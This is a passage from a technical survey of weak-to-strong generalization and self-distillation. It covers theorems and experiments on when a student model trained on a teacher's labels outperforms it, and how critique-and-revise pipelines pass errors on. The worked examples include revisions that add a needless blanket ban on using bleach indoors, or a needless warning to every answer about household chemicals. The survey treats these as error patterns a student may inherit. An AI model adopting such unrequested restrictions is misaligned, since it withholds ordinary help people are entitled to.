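The experiments show that a larger, better pretrained student often outperforms its teacher, but greater knowledge alone does not stop a student from learning the teacher's mistakes. Theories of weak-to-strong generalization offer different explanations for why a student might not learn them. The student may be unable to represent the mistakes, or training may end before it learns them. Its features may not carry the teacher's errors, or it may already know the right answers and need the labels only to identify the task.

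Most of these theories concern *regression*, where each label is a number and a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The models are usually linear, so each input has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. This is like training only the last layer of a neural network.

### Mistakes the student cannot represent

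Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure how far the trained student still disagrees with its teacher, as an average squared difference. They call this the *misfit* and prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. This bound holds for any teacher, but the student must meet three conditions. The functions it can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set. The set must contain the true function. Training must find the member of the set closest to the teacher.

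The proof is geometric. Picture every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The functions the student can learn form a region without dents. The truth lies inside it and the teacher usually lies outside, so training places the student at the point of the region nearest to the teacher. Now draw lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth. If the angle between them were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. Convexity keeps that step inside the region, but the student is already at the nearest point, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, extended to wider angles,

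(teacher to truth)² ≥ (student to truth)² + (student to teacher)²

which is the inequality above.

For a linear student, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the two sides are equal. The teacher's error then splits into a part the student can represent, which it copies, and a part it cannot, which it loses. In the example, the student copies 0.06 of the error and loses 0.04.

A student that can reproduce its teacher exactly has a misfit of zero, so the theorem guarantees it no gain. Extra flexibility therefore weakens the guarantee unless the student needs it to represent the true function. The expansion-based bounds also require a student that cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, but in their case this is because its predictions must be consistent across neighbouring inputs.

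A student gains from disagreeing with its teacher only if it can represent the true function. Charikar and colleagues showed this in a simulation by swapping the two models, which gave the teacher the better features. The teacher's labels were then almost correct, so the student's disagreement with them measured how much accuracy it had lost. A larger model does not always have better features. When the researchers cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one.

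The inequality was also tested on three datasets of molecular properties. The student used features from MolBERT, a pretrained model of chemical structures, and the teachers were much smaller networks with little pretraining. The student's gain closely followed its misfit. On one dataset, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the teacher with the lowest value of error minus misfit (0.90) also produced the best student. However, that student's error was 1.07, above the inequality's limit of 0.90. The simple inequality assumes unlimited data and a student that can represent the truth exactly, and a second theorem adds error terms for cases where these assumptions fail.

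*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, where the student's cross-entropy is lower than the teacher's by at least their disagreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. Ordinary training uses the order that penalises a student for giving low probability to answers to which the teacher gives high probability. The theorem requires the reverse order, which penalises a student for giving high probability to answers to which the teacher gives low probability. It also requires the set of possible students to be convex, which is not the case for the usual final layer of a classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore average the outputs of k such layers, which leaves an error term that vanishes as k grows.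 In their experiments, 100 layers were enough for the gain to follow the disagreement closely.

Fine-tuning a whole language model on written answers meets neither condition, because it uses the ordinary direction and the functions the model can learn do not form a convex set. The model can also fit far more of its teacher's mistakes than a single trained layer can. Burns and colleagues' students started to overfit their teachers' labels within one pass, so they could clearly represent many of the mistakes.

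### Mistakes the student learns late

A student that could copy all of its teacher's mistakes may still outperform the teacher if training stops early enough. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for *random feature networks*, two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. The student has many more neurons than the teacher. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, so only its small size limits its accuracy.

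The student starts from zero and learns each pattern in the teacher's output at a different speed. After training for a time t, it has learned a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of a pattern, where ψ measures how strongly the network's features express that pattern. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 4.9% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth consists of strong patterns and the teacher's errors mostly of weak ones, stopping at this point keeps nearly all of the truth. It also keeps only 0.24% of the squared error in the weak patterns, since 0.049² is about 0.0024. With unlimited training, the student would become a copy of its teacher.

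Filtering has a limit, which is easiest to see when the truth is a single pattern. If error is scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.10 reproduces 90% of the true pattern and adds some false patterns. The missing tenth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the teacher's error, and the false patterns contribute the other 0.09. Early stopping can remove the false patterns but can't restore the missing tenth, because the student learns only from the teacher's labels. The student's error is therefore at least 0.01, the square of the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues proved a general limit of the same kind, at three quarters of the square of the teacher's error.

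*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor. The result covers networks with a standard activation function (ReLU) and a truth made of a single pattern, and it assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which the paper's simulations support. When the truth mixes several patterns, the best stopping time for one may be wrong for another, so the improvement can fall short of the square.

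The limit does not apply to a student that starts from a pretrained model, since that student may already have learned the part of the pattern its teacher lacks. It also does not carry over directly to classification. A student that has learned only a tenth of the true pattern has a squared error of 0.81, but it still classifies every input correctly if the class depends only on whether the output is positive or negative. Wu and Sahai study a classification problem in which the teacher's labels are barely better than chance. Depending on the conditions, the student either classifies almost perfectly or does no better than chance.

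Developers can also filter errors with *ridge regularization*, a penalty on large weights that shrinks them towards zero. Suppose a true weight is 1 and the teacher's estimate of it contains random error with a variance of 0.25. The teacher's average squared error is 0.25. A student that shrinks the teacher's estimate to 80% has an error of

(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20

This is the best that shrinking can do here, so the student could not improve on a teacher that had already shrunk its estimate to 80%. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a similar result for large linear models. A student with the same features as its teacher can outperform it only if the teacher's penalty was too small. Even then, the student may not outperform the teacher if it has fewer training examples than features.

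The next issue is whether a student can also improve faster than its teacher as data increases. In many models, error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−r), where n is the number of examples. If r is ½, a hundred times more data reduces the error tenfold, and if r is 1, it reduces the error a hundredfold. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, worked out when the student has a larger r than its teacher:

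- If the teacher is optimally tuned, the student cannot have a larger r.
- If the teacher is poorly tuned and its error comes mainly from noise in its training sample, a student with the right penalty and size always can.
- If the teacher is poorly tuned and its error comes mainly from missing part of the truth, the student sometimes can.

In some cases, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the teacher's error never approaches zero, however much data the teacher gets. The first result does not contradict the quadratic improvement, because Oliveira and Paquette's teacher has unlimited data but too few neurons, and tuning in Wu and colleagues' sense would have given it more neurons.

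Experiments on language models give this explanation some support, because Burns and colleagues' students would often have done better if training had stopped earlier. But fine-tuning changes a language model's features, so the formula for learning speeds no longer holds exactly. The theory also requires the teacher's errors to lie in patterns the student learns slowly, but some errors are easy to learn, such as those Burns and colleagues introduced on the longest inputs.

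### Features that do not carry the teacher's errors

If the student's features differ from the teacher's, the student may avoid some of the teacher's errors without stopping training early. Moniri and Hassani describe two theories of this kind, both for linear models without a penalty on their weights. In the theory of Dong and colleagues (2025), noise in the training data causes nearly all of the teacher's error. The student inherits this noise along the directions its features share with the teacher's and reduces it along the others. For example, if the noise is spread evenly over 100 directions and the student shares 20 of them, it inherits all the noise in those 20 and reduces the noise in the other 80. The student does best when its features are concentrated in fewer directions than the teacher's. Xue and colleagues (2025) focus on what the teacher failed to learn, and argue that the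 gain depends on how much of this the student learned in pretraining.

Moniri and Hassani also model a student whose pretraining has already pointed it roughly towards the truth. They give this student a weaker penalty along one direction. The student can outperform even an optimally regularized teacher, but only if that direction is closely enough aligned with the truth.

These theories fit the experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. That link weakened considerably once the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy, so much of the apparent effect of similarity may come from the student being more accurate to begin with. The experiments also measured overlap in answers, while the theories are about overlap in features, and two models can give the same wrong answer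 for different reasons. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that a student can gain even when it has the same features and training rule as its teacher.

If a student copies only some of its teacher's errors, the most accurate teacher may not produce the best student. Suppose a linear student can represent the truth, and two teachers are available. The first has an error of 0.10, all of which the student can represent, so the student's error is also 0.10. The second has an error of 0.15, but the student can represent only 0.03 of it, so the student's error is 0.03.

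Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this idea for linear students that may learn from several teachers at once. They construct two cases in which the teachers have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when the largest part of the teachers' error falls outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it doesn't. In a simulated collection of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

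Unlabelled data cannot show which teacher is better. Li and Cai give an example with two possible truths. The inputs, both teachers' labels and both trained students are the same under each. Under one truth, the first teacher's student has an error 1 higher than its teacher's, and under the other its error is 3 lower. The second teacher's results are the reverse. A developer therefore needs some correct labels to choose between the teachers. The number needed depends mainly on how many candidate teachers there are, and much less on how many features the student has.

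Charikar and colleagues' rule for choosing a teacher also needs correct labels, because it uses the teacher's error as well as the misfit. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. Their results require a student whose output is a linear function of its training labels, which rules out fine-tuning a language model. They also leave open how often the most accurate teacher is the wrong choice in practice.

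### Knowledge that the labels bring out

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels mainly show a strong model which of its existing abilities to use. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) turn this into a mathematical model in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They treat a pretrained language model as a mixture of *latent concepts*, such as different styles of answering, each with its own rule for producing outputs. The teacher uses the right concept but applies it badly, and the student could apply that concept well but must first learn which one it is.

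In one example, the aim is to make a model talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B, the weak teacher, answered in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. The correct answer is Paul Newman.

They argue that plain fine-tuning on such labels cannot separate the two. In their model, fine-tuning leaves the student at a weighted average of the teacher and the original pretrained model. If η is the strength of the pull towards the original model, then

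student's error ≥ (1/(1+η))² · teacher's error + (η/(1+η))² · original model's error

The full bound has a third term, which is never negative, so the two sets of errors cannot cancel out. With η = 1, a teacher's error of 0.10 and an original model's error of 0.20, the student's error is at least 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075. This is below the teacher's error, so the bound allows the student to outperform its teacher, but more labels will not reduce the student's error to zero. The bound applies to teachers with systematic errors. If the teacher's errors are random, a student trained by plain fine-tuning can learn the correct answers, but it needs more labels than it would if every label were correct.

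GPT-3.5 showed the problem after fine-tuning on Falcon's answers. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it greeted the user like a pirate and said it would help, but gave no rhymes. Before fine-tuning, it had given words such as "conduct" and "construct".

Somerstep and colleagues propose rewriting the labels before training. They show the strong model several of the weak teacher's answers as examples, then ask it to answer each remaining prompt itself. Prompted this way, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate's voice and correctly named Paul Newman. The strong model has to infer the concept from the examples without imitating their factual errors. The proof assumes that it does this by Bayesian inference and that the right behaviour is already among its concepts, and it simplifies answers to numbers produced by linear rules. Much of the improvement happens before the final fine-tuning, because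 the rewritten labels are already better than the teacher's.

The pessimistic result about plain fine-tuning assumes fixed features, but a few theories let training change them. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents one such theory, which Moniri and Hassani illustrate with a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The conversation requires reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, and vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to the language. The teacher learns only the vocabulary. The student can already reason from pretraining, and learns the vocabulary from the teacher's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student can combine the two after a single training step, but note that too much training on the teacher's labels could make it forget how to reason. *From Linear to Nonlinear* studies a longer training process, in which a linear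 network teaches a nonlinear one that can represent more patterns.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) also analyses many training steps. The student learns to score answers and has a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed the feature needed for the target task to a space of s dimensions but has not identified it. The student learns this feature from the teacher's scores. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^1.5, regardless of how many dimensions the inputs have. The student keeps its other abilities as long as they have enough neurons.

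The proof guarantees only that the student's error on the target task falls to roughly the teacher's level, so it does not show that the student becomes more accurate than its teacher at that task. The student's advantage is that it keeps abilities the specialised teacher never had. The proof applies to two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, and it requires transforming the teacher's scores before training, which ordinary fine-tuning on written answers does not do.

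## Students identical to their teachers

A stronger student can beat its teacher because it has better features or more knowledge. In *self-distillation*, the student has neither advantage. It has the same architecture as its teacher and often trains on the same inputs, but it still sometimes beats its teacher.

### Born-again networks

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier until it stopped improving. They trained a second network with the same architecture, from a new random starting point, to match the first one's output probabilities. The table covers four sizes of DenseNet, a type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It shows the percentage of new images each network got wrong.

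| Parameters | Teacher | Student, teacher's probabilities only | Student, original labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 |

The smallest student almost matched the largest teacher, which had eight times as many parameters. Other results were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the two smaller DenseNets improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points and the two larger ones got slightly worse. Further rounds, with each student teaching the next, brought uneven gains that soon levelled off. Two small language models also improved, but only when the students trained on the real text too. The larger model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 71.87 to 68.56.

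The image students were more accurate than their teachers on new images, but they did not improve on the labels they were trained on. The teachers generally classified all the training images correctly, so the most likely class in each label was almost always right. The students' advantage must come from the probabilities in the labels. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a teacher that rates a photograph 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. Such *soft labels* show which classes resemble one another, and they vary less by chance than single class names do. But resemblance between classes explains only part of the advantage. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the probabilities of every class except the most likely one, all four students still beat their teachers, though by smaller margins.

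### A second dose of regularization

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out what happens in regression when training penalises complicated functions. We can split the labels into separate patterns, or directions. Training reproduces only a fraction of each one:

d / (d + c)

Here d measures how easily the model expresses the pattern, and c is the strength of the penalty. A student trained on the teacher's predictions shrinks every pattern a second time, and weak patterns lose more each time than strong ones.

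Suppose c = 1 and the labels contain a strong pattern with d = 9 and a weak one with d = 1. Each round of training then keeps 90% of the strong pattern and 50% of the weak one. Suppose the strong pattern is real, with a true size of 1, while the weak one is pure noise.

| | Strong pattern (truth: 1) | Weak pattern (truth: 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
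| Student | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.059 |
| Second student | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.079 |
| Third student | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.120 |

The first student is more accurate than its teacher because it loses more noise than signal. By the third student, so much signal is lost that the error exceeds the original teacher's. Mobahi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in the accuracy of image classifiers over more than ten rounds. In their theory, the regularization strength c also changes from round to round, and the predictions eventually shrink to zero.

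A heavier penalty on the teacher does not have the same effect as training a student. Cutting the weak pattern to 0.15 in one round would take c = 3, which keeps only 75% of the strong pattern, while the student keeps 81%. The best single penalty in this example, about c = 2, leaves an error of 0.073. Das and Sanghavi (2023) proved in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* that well-tuned self-distillation can beat the best single penalty in linear regression, for instance when stronger directions carry more of the true signal. They also proved that it sometimes brings no improvement.

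Stopping training early has a different effect from self-distillation. Mobahi and colleagues trained new networks only until their training loss matched that of each self-distilled network, and the two groups had different test accuracies.

If c is zero, every fraction is 1 and the teacher fits its labels exactly. A student trained on the same inputs then reproduces its teacher, no matter how many rounds follow.

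### Averaging labels over similar inputs

Self-distillation has more to offer when some of the original labels are wrong. Take 100 similar photographs of cats, 70 labelled "cat" and 30 labelled "dog". Suppose a network's probability of "cat" for each photograph is halfway between that photograph's own label and the average label of all 100. For a mislabelled photograph, the teacher's probability is

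½ · 0 + ½ · 0.70 = 0.35

so the teacher calls it a dog. The student applies the same rule to the teacher's probabilities, which still average 0.70:

½ · 0.35 + ½ · 0.70 = 0.525

The student classifies it as a cat. Its probability for the correctly labelled photographs drops from 0.85 to 0.775, so it gets all 100 right, but with less confidence.

Das and Sanghavi proved that a student identical to its teacher can outperform it in a two-class problem with randomly flipped labels. In one of their settings, 40% of the labels are wrong, the teacher is 60% accurate and the student is 100% accurate. If few enough labels are wrong, the teacher also gets everything right, and if too many are wrong, both fail. The proof assumes that all members of a class are equally similar and have nothing in common with the other class.

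In Das and Sanghavi's experiments with image classifiers, students trained only on the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the labels were clean, and gained more as the noise increased. The born-again networks did improve on clean labels, but Das and Sanghavi trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which may explain the difference. They also found that with 30% or 50% of the labels wrong, it can help to give the teacher's predictions a weight above 1 and the original labels a negative weight, which pushes the student away from the original labels.

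*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) extended the analysis to many classes. Each round averages the labels of inputs with similar features. A few rounds bring out the clusters that correspond to classes, but further rounds blur the classes together, because different classes also share some features. When noise is heavy, a single round can do better than several if the student's target is split evenly between the teacher's two most likely classes.

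This kind of averaging cannot correct systematic errors either, such as the wrong labels on the sarcastic reviews.

### More rounds with the original labels

Repeated self-distillation need not eventually make the model worse if each student also trains on the original labels. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) studied this for linear regression in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, and chose the balance between teacher and labels separately for each round. An ordinary penalty has one setting that controls every direction in the data. Each round adds another setting, and if the data vary in r directions, r rounds are enough to reach the lowest error that any number of rounds could achieve.

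In the best case, the excess error is about r times smaller than with the best ordinary penalty. This requires every direction to have a different strength and the truth to lie along the strongest one. The paper also proves an advantage over a single round of self-distillation, but the constants are so small that the theorem guarantees one only when r exceeds about 500. On real regression datasets, repeated self-distillation reduced the error by up to 47%.

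Someone training a model on its own revisions usually has no original labels to mix in, and tuning the mix requires held-out data with trustworthy labels. The rise and fall in performance that Mobahi and colleagues describe is therefore the closer comparison to training on self-revised data.

### Too few pseudolabels and too many

A student with no penalty copies its teacher if it trains on the teacher's own inputs. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that this can change when the student gets a limited number of new inputs. Teacher and student are both linear models with p weights, and each uses the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The teacher learns from fewer than p noisy examples, so it fits the noise as well as the signal. It then labels m new inputs for the student to train on.

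If the number of examples, m, is at least the number of weights, p, the teacher's labels determine every weight and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the labels. Training gives the student the set with the smallest norm, which keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that the m inputs determine.

A model with two weights can show the trade-off. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the teacher has learned (1, 1), so its second weight is all error. The first feature has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. The teacher's average squared error is 9·0² + 1·1² = 1.

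- With no examples, the student's weights are (0, 0), and its error is 9.
- With one example, the input (3, 1), the teacher's label is 4. The smallest weights that give 4 are (1.2, 0.4), and the student's error is 9·0.2² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- With two different examples, neither a multiple of the other, the student recovers (1, 1), and its error is 1 again.

The student does best with one example, because a typical input contains much more of the first feature than of the second and so gives more information about the weight that matters. But an unlucky input can make the student do worse. For instance, its error is 2.88 when (0.5, 1) is the only example. The theory averages the error over all random draws of the input.

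In general, the student keeps a larger share of the teacher's weights in directions where the inputs vary more. With too few examples, it loses too much of the signal. As the number of examples m approaches p, it recovers all of the teacher's weights, including their errors, and its advantage disappears. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion and never outperforms the teacher.

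The paper works out the helpful range for inputs whose i-th direction has variance i^(−α), so the variance falls faster with i when α is larger. The table gives results from simulations with 400 weights and a teacher that had 200 noisy examples.

| α | Noise variance | Numbers of pseudolabels with which the student beat its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | more than about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | all numbers shown, with the gain fading near 400 |
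| 2.2 | 0.5 | more than about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, or more than about 29 |

The last row probably has two separate ranges because a very noisy teacher is so inaccurate that ignoring most of its output is an improvement.

For these inputs, the student outperforms its teacher over a wide range of training set sizes. It needs a minimum number of examples, and beyond that it keeps some advantage almost until it has one example per weight. With more examples than that, it only matches its teacher. The teacher in this theory is also easy to beat, because it has too few examples and no penalty, and a well-chosen penalty would have prevented some of its errors.

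A second model in the paper gives the teacher and student separate sets of random features. In this model, the student can outperform its teacher only if it has more features. If the number of features limits the student, it needs enough pseudolabels to outperform the teacher, and extra ones do no harm. Too many pseudolabels do harm only when using fewer would have filtered out the teacher's errors.

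### What carries over to language models

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites a study of language models as evidence that the same pattern holds at scale. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) pretrained students on teachers' next-token probabilities alone, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Some students predicted real text better than their teachers, but only with limited training data. When the researchers increased the data, up to 512 billion tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

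The shape fits the theory, but these students were larger than their teachers, so the study does not show that a student identical to its teacher can outperform it. Busbridge and colleagues explain only the end point. A larger student can represent everything its teacher does, and with enough examples it will. They say this does not explain why the student was ahead of its teacher to begin with.

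In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested a student identical to its teacher. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, with different random seeds. Compared with the same model trained without a teacher, the student had 1.0% lower perplexity on text like its training data and 3.5% lower perplexity on other kinds of text. Its accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 1.5% higher in relative terms, or well under one percentage point.

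The student made these gains while training on real text as well as the teacher's predictions. The predictions made up only 20% to 40% of the loss in the best runs, and training on them alone was generally worse. The teacher had also read a different sample of the same text collection, so its predictions may have carried information from documents the student never saw. Like the language models of Furlanello and colleagues, this student learned partly from correct labels, which a student trained only on revisions lacks.

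A more transferable idea is that limiting training can itself filter errors, as early stopping does in the theory of Medvedev and colleagues. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar effect for linear models trained on each example once, even when the student is identical to its teacher. For self-generated data, this means that a larger set of revisions may bring the student closer to its teacher, including the teacher's faults, so developers would have to compare several sizes to find out whether more data helps.

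The analogy to fine-tuning is limited because the student in these theories starts from zero, so anything it fails to learn is absent from the result. A fine-tuned model starts from existing weights and keeps its earlier behavior where it fails to learn. If the student began as an exact copy of its teacher, limited training would not filter out the teacher's errors, because the student would already have them. In the procedure of Bai and colleagues, the student starts from the pretrained model instead, so where it learns little from the revisions, it keeps that model's behavior, which may be better or worse.

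The other limit is that these mechanisms, like early stopping, remove only errors that form weak patterns. If the teacher adds a needless warning to every answer about household chemicals, the pattern is strong, so the student will probably keep it.

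## Teachers that see a critique the student never sees

A born-again network receives the same inputs as its teacher. In critique-and-revise, the teacher and student may have the same weights, but the teacher uses a principle, a draft and a critique to write the revision, while the student receives only the prompt as input.

### Context distillation

*Context distillation* trains a model to answer without a piece of text as it answered with the text in view. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Their model behaved more like a helpful and honest assistant after reading 14 invented conversations. To get the same behaviour without the conversations, they trained the model to minimise

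KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where C is the conversations, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the one in training. Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves has a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next. Context distillation trains it to expect 64 straight away, while fine-tuning on the list teaches it to count but not to start at 64. People who compared the two versions preferred the model that read the conversations to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little.

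*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to instructions, worked examples and written reasoning. The table gives three of the paper's results. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer.

| What only the teacher had | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (ROUGE-L) | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Eight worked database queries (% exactly right) | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
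| Written working for eight-digit additions (% right) | 0 | 95 | 93 |

Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's score as a rough upper limit on the student's, except when several teachers with different contexts supply the labels. In their addition experiment, they discarded the teacher's working and trained the student on the final answers alone, much as Bai and colleagues discard the critique.

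### What the student learns to imitate

Let x be the prompt, k the principle, d the draft, c the critique and y the revision. After one round of revision, the labels follow the distribution

T(y | x) = Σ P(k) · P(d | x) · P(c | x, d, k) · P(y | x, d, c, k)

where the sum runs over all principles, drafts and critiques. The student with the lowest cross-entropy matches this average. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) derives the same kind of average for other hidden contexts and splits the student's loss into two parts:

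average KL(teacher ‖ student) = KL(T ‖ student) + I(answer; context | prompt)

Training can reduce the first part to zero. The second part, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which context the teacher saw, and no student that sees only the prompt can reduce it.

Suppose the draft about bathroom mould recommends mixing bleach with vinegar and scrubbing the mould while it is dry, which spreads spores. The model then writes one of three equally likely critiques. The table shows how often the revision contains each fault.

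| Critique | Says to mix the products | Bans bleach from the house | Says to scrub dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture gives off poisonous gas | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| The mixture is poisonous, and the user should open a window | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| The mixture is poisonous, and nobody should ever use bleach indoors | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 0% | 30% | 90% |

A student that matches the average bans bleach in 30% of its answers, while the teacher does so 90% of the time after the wrong critique. The ban also appears in 30% of the labels, so averaging alone does not correct the error. But averaging makes the ban a minority pattern, which low-temperature decoding can remove if the good answers are worded similarly enough. The mutual information between the choice of critique and the presence of the ban is about 0.50 nats, and that much of the loss remains however long the student trains.

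The advice to scrub dry survives because all three critiques overlook it. More critiques from the same model would probably overlook it too.

How widely an error can spread therefore depends on its source. If only one of Bai and colleagues' 16 principles causes a mistake, the mistake can affect at most about 6% of first revisions. But a falsehood the model has learned can enter the draft, the critique and the revision under any principle.

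### Improving on the drafts without a noise theorem

Let Q be the share of answers that meet the chosen standard. Then

Q(student) − Q(drafts) = [Q(revisions) − Q(drafts)] + [Q(student) − Q(revisions)]

The first bracket is the gain from revising, and the second is what the student loses or adds when it imitates the revisions. In the earlier example, revising raised quality from 50% to 80%, so a student that lost 5 points through imperfect imitation would still beat the drafts by 25 points. For the student to beat the drafts, the revisions only have to be better on average, by more than the student loses in imitating them. The errors need not be random, the inputs need not expand, and the student doesn't need better features than its teacher. With Snell and colleagues' task instructions, the student kept about 75% of the teacher's gain.

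To beat the revisions, the student has to make the second bracket positive, and exact imitation makes it zero.

A model may appear to outperform its training data for a trivial reason. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models filter their own answers to school mathematics problems, then trained them on the answers that remained. Two of the trained models scored higher than the filtered answers, a difference the researchers traced to formatting. Before training, the strict grader had rejected some correct answers because they were not in the required form. This problem disappeared after one round of training.

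### When judging an answer is easier than writing it

Song and colleagues define the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement a model gets by filtering its answers with its own judgements:

gap = quality of the answers it keeps − quality of all its answers

They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model judge each one. For mathematics and sudoku, the model reasoned before judging. For trivia, they used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". The table shows the percentage of Qwen2's answers that were correct before filtering, with the gap in brackets.

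| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2 (+0.2) | 76.4 (+2.4) | 81.7 (+2.5) |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 6.5 (−0.1) | 29.1 (+0.8) | 41.5 (+0.3) |
| Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 0.7 (−0.1) | 2.1 (−0.1) | 8.8 (+17.0) |

Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but only the largest models benefited from checking, since a check is useful only to a model that can carry it out. For trivia, the researchers suggest that a model either learned the fact or did not, so judging its answer adds almost nothing. They also found that, with a fixed judge, the gap shrinks as the model writing the answers gets stronger, because its remaining errors are harder to spot.

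Later measurements complicate the result for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on basketball games from around 2013. It gave the correct final score 50% of the time, but accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

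Song and colleagues asked models to reject their own wrong answers, whereas in the basketball study the researchers supplied the wrong scores. A model already finds its own mistakes plausible, so it probably has more trouble rejecting them than someone else's. Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new ones. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one as correct. A critic may therefore approve outdated advice that it would no longer write.

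To revise a draft, a model has to notice a fault and also produce a better answer. A small model might see that a sudoku is wrong and still be unable to solve it. But revision can succeed even when none of the drafts is good, in which case filtering has nothing to keep. Revision is easiest when the model can delete the fault, such as advice to mix bleach and vinegar, and hardest when the repair needs a fact that the model does not know.

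### Training only where the teacher's answers agree

In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) gave a teacher useful information and tried to pass on only the reliable part to a student. Both models were Qwen3-4B-Base and saw the same questions, but only the teacher saw the mathematical document each question was based on. The teacher wrote eight solutions to each of 551 questions. If at least four reached the same final answer, the student trained on those solutions. Otherwise the program skipped the question. It also discarded solutions that mentioned the document.

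The table compares this method with training on all the teacher's solutions. The first two columns give accuracy on 50 held-out questions, and the last two give average accuracy on four public mathematics tests.

| Training | Student | Teacher, with document | Public tests, majority of eight answers | Public tests, one greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 54% | 74% | 32.3% | 40.3% |
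| Agreeing solutions only | 62% | 68% | 35.4% | 40.0% |

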